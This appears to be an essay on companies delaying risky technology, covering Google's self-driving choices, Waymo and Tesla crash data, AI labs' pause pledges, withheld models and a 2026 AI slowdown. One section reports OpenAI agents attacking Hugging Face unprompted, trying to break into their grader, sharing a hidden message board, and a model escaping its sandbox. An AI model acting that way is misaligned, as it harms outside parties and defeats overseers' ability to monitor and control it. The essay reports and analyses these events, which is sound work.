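Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In a government study it also cited, some drivers took up to 17 seconds, enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at highway speed. A driver who takes the wheel in time may still not know what the surrounding cars are doing. Gulf Times reported that Krafcik called this a loss of "contextual awareness".

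In the chemical engineers' terms, the cameras, the signed promises and the threat of losing the car were safeguards around a hazard. They failed even with employees whose company was filming them, and paying customers would have had less reason to follow the rules. Google chose to remove the hazard by designing a car that never hands control back.

Accounts differ on when the test took place and how quickly Google made its decision, but all give inattention as the main reason. Google and Teller date the test to 2012, while Krafcik, who did not join until 2015, put it in 2013. CleanTechnica reported that the decision came within days of the napping incident, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that it spent time looking for fixes.

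### What rivals did

Tesla released its own Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in October 2015, the same month that Google published its explanation.

Uber aimed for full automation but used human backup drivers in its test cars. In March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the backup driver had been looking at a phone. Google had seen the same inattention in its commuters, but Uber's driver was paid to watch. Uber gave up its self-driving program in 2020, according to Fortune (2024). Waymo also uses trained drivers in its tests, so it still relies on human backups during development, though not in its product.

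Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also avoided the handoff problem by choosing full automation, but it expanded fast and lost its business by deploying its cars before they could handle a rare kind of crash. In August 2023 California allowed it to sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. That October another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit and dragged her. Regulators suspended Cruise's driverless service in the city, and the company soon halted operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024 and moved the work to driver assistance for its own cars.

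Fortune left open whether Waymo had avoided such accidents through better safeguards or luck. Each rival was stopped by a single crash, so comparing the companies cannot show which it was.

### Crashes on Autopilot

The best evidence about the route Google rejected comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA excluded 165 because another vehicle was at fault, 81 because Autopilot was not fully engaged or was irrelevant, and 131 because the evidence was unclear. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

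For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. In the other 50, the hazard was visible for less time than the Virginia Tech drivers needed to regain control, so even an immediate alarm might have come too late for a driver who had stopped watching. In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable data on braking and steering, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

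These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with few limits on the system's use. It also objected to the name Autopilot and to a design that switched off steering assistance when drivers tried to adjust the wheel. Other makers' systems let drivers steer and then resumed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had earlier concluded that Tesla's design let drivers rely on it too much, according to Just Auto.

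Car makers therefore had a third option of selling Level 2 with stricter safeguards. Tesla moved in that direction in December 2023, when it recalled every model with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings. When the agency closed its case in April 2024, it opened another into whether the recall had worked (The Washington Times, 2024).

This evidence does not show that Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

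### How the driverless cars compare

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after the commuter test. It publishes its crash record, which covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. The rates below, from Waymo, are crashes per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
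| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower |
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower |

That works out to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 the total had passed 270 million miles, with 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had.

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, and Waymo weights them toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes. The comparison group includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the record does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober professional in a new car. The percentages also depend heavily on the human rate used for comparison. Waymo's injury rate is 0.70 in San Francisco and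 0.91 in Los Angeles, while the human rates are 7.25 and 2.42. The difference in human rates explains most of the gap between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 62% reduction in Los Angeles.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

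Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Americans suffer a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so the expected number of deaths for human drivers over the distance Waymo has covered is only about three. With so few expected deaths, a comparison of deaths alone would still be very uncertain. Waymo selects and publishes the analysis itself, but the analysis uses crash reports that Waymo must file with the government, and outsiders can repeat the calculation.

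The biggest gap in the record is that it excludes freeways. Google had its highway system nearly ready in 2012, but according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo became the first company to offer driverless taxi rides on American freeways only in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a closed section of Route 101, and earlier fixes had not stopped such incidents. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too, although the order did not apply there. Later that month, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

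Waymo's earlier pause in freeway service, from May to the end of July, gives some idea of how much business a company loses during such a delay. Its California rides fell from a peak of 330,400 a week in April to an average of about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to about 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, notes that the dip coincided with the pause, though other causes may have contributed. Waymo kept most of its business because it could still use ordinary streets.

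Waymo is also far larger than its rivals. In May 2026 it was providing 500,000 trips a week across the country, according to the Miami Herald. Tesla began rolling out cars without safety monitors across the Austin area in June 2026, according to The News International's *Tesla officially rolls out first driverless robotaxis in Austin* (2026). City officials counted about 50 Tesla taxis there and more than 250 Waymos, according to IT之家's *特斯拉在奥斯汀推出无安全员自动驾驶出租车服务* (2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla said in September it had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. That is rapid growth, but Waymo had driven more than 270 times as far by June, and a million miles is too few to judge serious crashes, because human drivers would average only about a quarter of one over that distance.

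### Why Google could afford to wait alone

Google delayed unilaterally, asking nothing of its rivals and keeping to its plan after Tesla released Autopilot. It could do this partly because it earned more than $10 billion in 2012, mostly from advertising, and could pay for years of research without a self-driving product to sell. Tesla was losing money in 2015 and needed features that would sell cars.

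Google also had no car sales to protect. A car maker that refuses to offer highway assistance may lose buyers to a competitor that offers it. Google gave up only the income it might have earned from a new product.

Waymo could also enter the market late. Tesla sold Autopilot for years before Waymo had a public driverless service, but passengers choose a taxi company each time they ride, and a city can have several. In the worked example of two developers, by contrast, one that waits while its rival rushes has only a 10% chance of the prize. The companies' risks were also mostly separate. Any company's crashes could hurt passengers and pedestrians, but when Cruise's crash led regulators to suspend Cruise, Waymo kept running. Google could therefore benefit from its own caution even if Tesla did not wait.

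The decision would have been harder if any of these conditions had been missing. The case shows that a company can wait while its rivals go ahead if it can withstand losing the early market. But it provides little evidence about a contest in which the first developer might take everything or a rival's mistake might harm everyone.

### Restraint or a better business

Google's decision looks like restraint because its engineers believed the highway-driving system was finished, and the company had planned it as a quick way to get a product to market. However, these accounts all come from the company and date from after the decision. Google published its own account in the month Tesla released a competing system, when Google had a commercial reason to call such systems unsafe.

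Google also had business reasons to switch. It wrote that it was "also persuaded by the opportunity to help everyone get around", including people who cannot drive. Serving everyone has a social benefit and gives Google a much larger market. A driverless taxi company can also save the cost of a driver on every trip. CleanTechnica lists liability as another reason for dropping the highway system, since Google might have had to pay for crashes caused by inattentive customers.

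Google most likely skipped partial automation because the test changed its estimates of both the danger and the profit. A company that expects to be blamed for its customers' deaths has a selfish reason to prevent them. This makes the case weaker evidence that Google sacrificed profit for safety, but it also suggests that liability can make waiting more attractive. It is still uncertain whether the slower route was the better business. By Hubbard's figures, nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger aboard, and building its lead took more than a decade of spending.

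### The people a delay might have harmed

Google's choice may also have led to deaths. Drivers fall asleep, drink and text in cars without automation too, and a Level 2 system can keep a drowsy driver in the lane. If such systems prevent more crashes than they cause, withholding one means more people are injured while engineers work on something better.

Partial automation could prevent many crashes even if it improved safety only slightly, because many more people can use it. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 47 serious crashes in 220.6 million miles. At the same human crash rate, a Level 2 system that prevented only 5% of serious crashes would avoid 47 in about 4.1 billion miles, and Tesla owners have driven billions of miles on Autopilot. Serious crashes are rarer per mile on freeways, so the system would need more miles there. If it instead raised serious crashes by 5%, it would add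 47 over the same distance. NHTSA's data cannot show whether Level 2 systems reduce or increase serious crashes, so neither Google's defenders nor its critics can reliably count the lives at stake.

The argument against delaying driverless cars is stronger when they already have a good safety record. When Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, the company estimated that they were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that scale, a year's delay would mean about 45 more such crashes. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who analyzed the company's data, makes a public-health case for the technology in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). His case applies to the city streets where Waymo has collected its evidence, but not yet to freeways.

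Automatic emergency braking offered some of the benefit of partial automation without asking drivers to supervise a computer. The person drives and the computer brakes only when a collision is close, so the driver has no added reason to look away. Car makers were already selling these systems when Google's employees began their commutes.

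## AI companies' pledges to pause and models held back, 2018 to mid-2026

Google kept its highway-driving system off the market without having promised to, whereas leading AI companies published promises to hold back long before they had a model they thought dangerous enough to require it. Between 2018 and 2026, the AI companies rewrote these promises so that waiting depended more and more on what rivals did.

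### Promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

This promise went further than any later one, because it would have ended the race rather than slowed one developer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader would have less reason to cut safety if the runner-up joined it. But OpenAI was to decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI, and it is not known to have stepped aside for anyone. In April 2026 it published new principles that omit the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles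 with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made a more detailed promise in the first version of its responsible scaling policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy ranked models by danger, loosely following the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens, and put Anthropic's own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build more capable models before it had the safeguards for their level.

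The company planned to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model that barely avoided the warning at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the danger level.

Anthropic was promising to delay unilaterally. It wrote that the existence of other companies' dangerous models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Its partners would keep the models they already had, which would have limited the cost of a delay.

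At level 3, Anthropic would have been waiting mainly for better security and misuse filters, which engineers knew roughly how to build. But when it announced the policy, Anthropic said that level 4 might require methods that were still unsolved research problems, such as examining a model's internal workings to show that it was unlikely to do something catastrophic, so nobody could have said how long a pause at that level would last.

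At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each chose its own thresholds, and none made its promise depend on the others keeping theirs. The agreement included no inspections or penalties, whereas the Montreal Protocol was backed by trade restrictions.

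### Exceptions for careless rivals

In October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit, Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company still promised to pause training if it lacked the required security, but it added an exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would then add little to a danger that already existed. If it did, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

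OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025 and announced it more openly. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove it. The exception also covers OpenAI's highest danger level, at which the company otherwise promises to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

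Two companies with this rule could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since neither may have weaker safeguards than the other. The rule gives less protection when a rival's safeguards are very weak. Suppose OpenAI's normal safeguards take four months to build and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that took one month. OpenAI could then release after little more than a month if it judged that the total risk would hardly change, which is easier to conclude the more dangerous the rival's model already is.

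### Anthropic drops the unilateral pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates the company's own plans, which hold regardless of what others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include the strongest safety requirements, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company now sets nonbinding public safety goals for itself and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some cases.

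In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay models in two situations, but only models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such a case, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay when a close competitor is careless about catastrophic risk.

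The companies' answers to one question show how far the promises had moved:

| Promise | What happens if a rival goes ahead without adequate safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic keeps to its own safeguards, except in an extreme emergency |
| Seoul, May 2024 | No exception for rivals' behavior |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
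| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic makes no promise to delay |

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. The company said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

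Whether a lone pause would backfire is uncertain. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe, because its rivals slow down somewhat too. But Gan's baseline treats all developers as equally careful, so it leaves out Anthropic's concern that a careful developer that pauses would lose ground to less careful ones.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available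 by the time such studies finished. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment likewise mostly broke their pledges when they did not know where the danger began.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said achieving it would likely require help from national security agencies. The company could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

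Anthropic's account also lists successes. The old policy pushed the company to build filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy. This is good evidence that a written promise can speed up work on safeguards, but it doesn't show that the promise would have held through an expensive pause, because Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be that hard.

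The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. In Anthropic's defense, the 2023 policy let the board approve amendments after consulting the company's independent trust. But the clause about rivals was meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and the company abandoned it when competition grew. Rivals could not have treated the clause as a credible commitment, because Anthropic could withdraw it with little harm except to its reputation.

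The conditional promise is more believable in that keeping it would be in the company's own interest in a stag hunt. But it requires evidence about competitors, and Anthropic decides for itself whether that evidence is strong enough. It acknowledges that it will often have too little to know which situation applies. If two developers adopted the same appendix, each could continue development while it waited for proof of the other's caution. Published risk reports may help, but only if competitors publish them too.

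### GPT-2 and the first Claude

Companies have also held back finished models, usually without a written promise requiring them to. Two early cases are now of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than today's.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text in a similar style, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. In the meantime it worked with outside researchers to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect its writing.

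While OpenAI was withholding the full-size GPT-2, other developers trained similar models. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, which had taken about $50,000 worth of computing to train. The same month, the chip maker Nvidia announced that it had trained a similar model more than five times as large. When OpenAI released the full version, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous, and the episode doesn't show which. OpenAI delayed only the release and continued to develop larger models. In May 2020 it announced GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

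Anthropic gave up more by delaying in 2022. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring or summer of that year and used it for safety research instead of selling it, because the company wanted more time for testing and did not want to speed up an AI race. On November 30 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which started such a race and reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after a wait of seven months to a year, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

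Anthropic's delay was conditional in practice. The company held Claude back while a release would have advanced the public frontier, and stopped holding it back once a rival had advanced it. It kept developing the model throughout. Anthropic did not announce the delay, so OpenAI had no public restraint to match. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumors of a chatbot at Anthropic had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to launch their own. If so, they thought Anthropic was about to release a model that it was holding back.

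### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Without human help, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave access to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organizations so they could test their own products before attackers had such a tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). It later extended access to several hundred organizations concerned with infrastructure, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported.

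The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted, but it had filters that passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters also caught some legitimate scientific and security work, which Anthropic expected to happen less often over time. In the chemical engineers' terms, Anthropic had waited for safeguards around a hazard that was still there, not for a safer design, and this helps explain why the wait was short.

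Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview and developing new models while it restricted access. Its report accompanying the announcement said that staff had used an early version since February 24, the day the new scaling policy took effect. Before giving staff wide access, the company had held a 24-hour review, its first for any model, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. It was already developing its next generation of models for general release. The two training delays it disclosed in August were separate from the decision to restrict access. Anthropic therefore lost sales by withholding Mythos Preview, but it kept its technical lead and could still use the model in its own work.

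Anthropic stated explicitly that its scaling policy did not require any of this. In its October 2024 policy, the company had written only that it was considering limited or phased access for models with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic therefore held back more than its written promise required, six weeks after weakening that promise. Some observers suspected marketing, as critics had with GPT-2, because a model described as too dangerous to sell sounds like the most powerful one available. The newsletter item *Behold Mythos!* mentions this suspicion but calls the split between a restricted model and a filtered public one reasonable while security teams prepare. Publicity may well have offset part of the cost of the delay, but it does not explain why Anthropic gave software makers early access to look for flaws.

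By April 30, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 generally available (Willison, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-5.5's hacking skills similar to those of Mythos Preview. On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and the earlier GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, though the network had no one defending it.

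These scores measure the models' abilities, not all of which were available to every customer. OpenAI also gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities. By the end of April, both companies were restricting the most dangerous uses, but OpenAI was selling its model to unvetted customers while Anthropic was still holding Mythos Preview back.

Anthropic could not have kept the skill scarce for long. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's finding that hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and independent work, rather than from special training. Any developer that makes its models better at programming will therefore probably make them better at hacking too. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed to an analysis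 in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to withhold their best models, defenders might have gained only a little more time.

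## The AI slowdown of August to December 2026

About three weeks after Anthropic announced that it would not sell Mythos Preview to the public, OpenAI was selling a model with similar hacking skills. A developer that wants more time than that has to slow the training of new models, and preferably its rivals' training too. Between August and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training, and leaders of the four biggest AI companies said the industry should slow down.

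### A statement from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI research if that became necessary, but they did not ask any company to slow down.

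Some of the signers were senior enough to slow their own companies, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the government for help because of competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In a stag hunt, developers can coordinate more easily if they see that their rivals are worried too. But signing requires little sacrifice, and most signers could not commit their employers to anything.

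### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pause

During a test of hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack.

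Heath (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a developer runs a model. The delay was unilateral, since no rival had agreed to pause too, and it affected training rather than just a release.

The pause is weaker evidence of how developers that have not had an accident would act. A company whose supervision has just failed has selfish reasons to stop and fix it, as Waymo did when its cars kept driving into closed sections of freeway. Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

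### Four AI leaders in nine hours

Amodei made that argument on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that called for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done little harm only because they were not more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

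Three rivals endorsed the essay the day it was published (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published it at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Musk had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., though he added that "the details need working through".

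Altman also said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That could be a sacrifice, although a company may postpone a share sale for many reasons. The endorsements themselves required no sacrifice, and nobody had yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

Amodei wanted the time for work on *alignment* (making models reliably do what people intend). He believed that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, models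 misbehaved in ways that researchers could examine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan combines different kinds of delay. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
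- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Its part in the others would depend on rivals and governments.

The embedded evaluators, from groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, are meant to provide verification. They would check whether a company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training and its finished models. Access to training matters because outsiders can see little of it. Anthropic's two delays in early 2026, for example, were not public until August. An evaluator working in the building might be able to confirm that a training run has not started. An evaluator might also have noticed OpenAI's shared message board, which could easily have gone undetected in a test of a finished model.

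Altman replied within hours, promising that OpenAI would accept evaluators too (reply reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators.

The most detailed criticism of the evaluators came from Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei had cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that these supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the AI evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Karpf compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company, before Enron collapsed.

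Amodei replied partly in the original essay, which asked governments to require the same access at other companies, and partly in November, when he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law. Such a law would give the evaluators legal backing, but it would not settle who pays them.

Karpf's objection is strongest if the evaluators must decide whether a model is safe, because that takes judgment, and evaluators who hope for a job may be lenient. Checking that a delay is real takes less judgment. Evaluators need only see whether training has started and be free to tell others. A company could remove them, but rivals would notice and could stop waiting. Rivals would be less likely to notice if the evaluators stayed but gradually stopped asking awkward questions.

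### The antitrust problem

An agreement between AI developers to slow down may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If four car makers agreed to improve their cars more slowly, buyers would get worse cars and could sue. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and suggested a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety discussions.

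Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, and they are asking for triple damages and a court order. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. The complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses,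 and it does not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

If the race is a stag hunt, each developer needs to convince the others that it would wait if they did, but the statements that would convince them are also evidence of an agreement. Private talks would leave no public record, but they would look more like a conspiracy if anyone found out.

Developers can avoid the problem by acting alone, since the law does not stop a company from deciding by itself to slow down. They can also ask for a law that binds everyone, as DuPont asked for a worldwide limit on CFCs. AI companies could then share safety research, as the CFC makers shared toxicity tests, and let regulators set the pace.

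Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could also protect agreements on prices or customers. But talks without an exemption may not be able to cover the pace of development, which is the subject of the lawsuit. If the plaintiffs win, a court could forbid the companies from coordinating on pace at all.

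### The White House Accord

The federal government could have set a common pace, but its first agreement with the companies concerned how they manage risk. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The audits are to be independent, and the companies also agreed to guard against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

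At the same event, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers despite local opposition. More data centers would give developers more computing power for training. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Amodei was more positive, noting that the accord recommended for the whole industry steps similar to embedded evaluators. If companies follow it, they will have some of the verification that a slowdown would need. But the accord is voluntary, so it gives a developer little assurance about what its rivals will do.

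### The argument from China

Even a binding American law would not slow Chinese developers. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger national security.

The size of the American lead limits the total delay, whether companies stop or slow down. Suppose the lead is nine months and Chinese developers keep advancing at the Americans' old speed. If the Americans stop completely, they lose their lead in nine months. If they slow to two-thirds of their old speed, they lose it in 27 months, after making 18 months' worth of progress. Either way, they have given up nine months of progress by the time China catches up.

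In his November essay, Amodei wrote that democracies' lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That is less than the extra year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, democracies can't delay that long and stay ahead unless they lengthen their lead or China slows down too.

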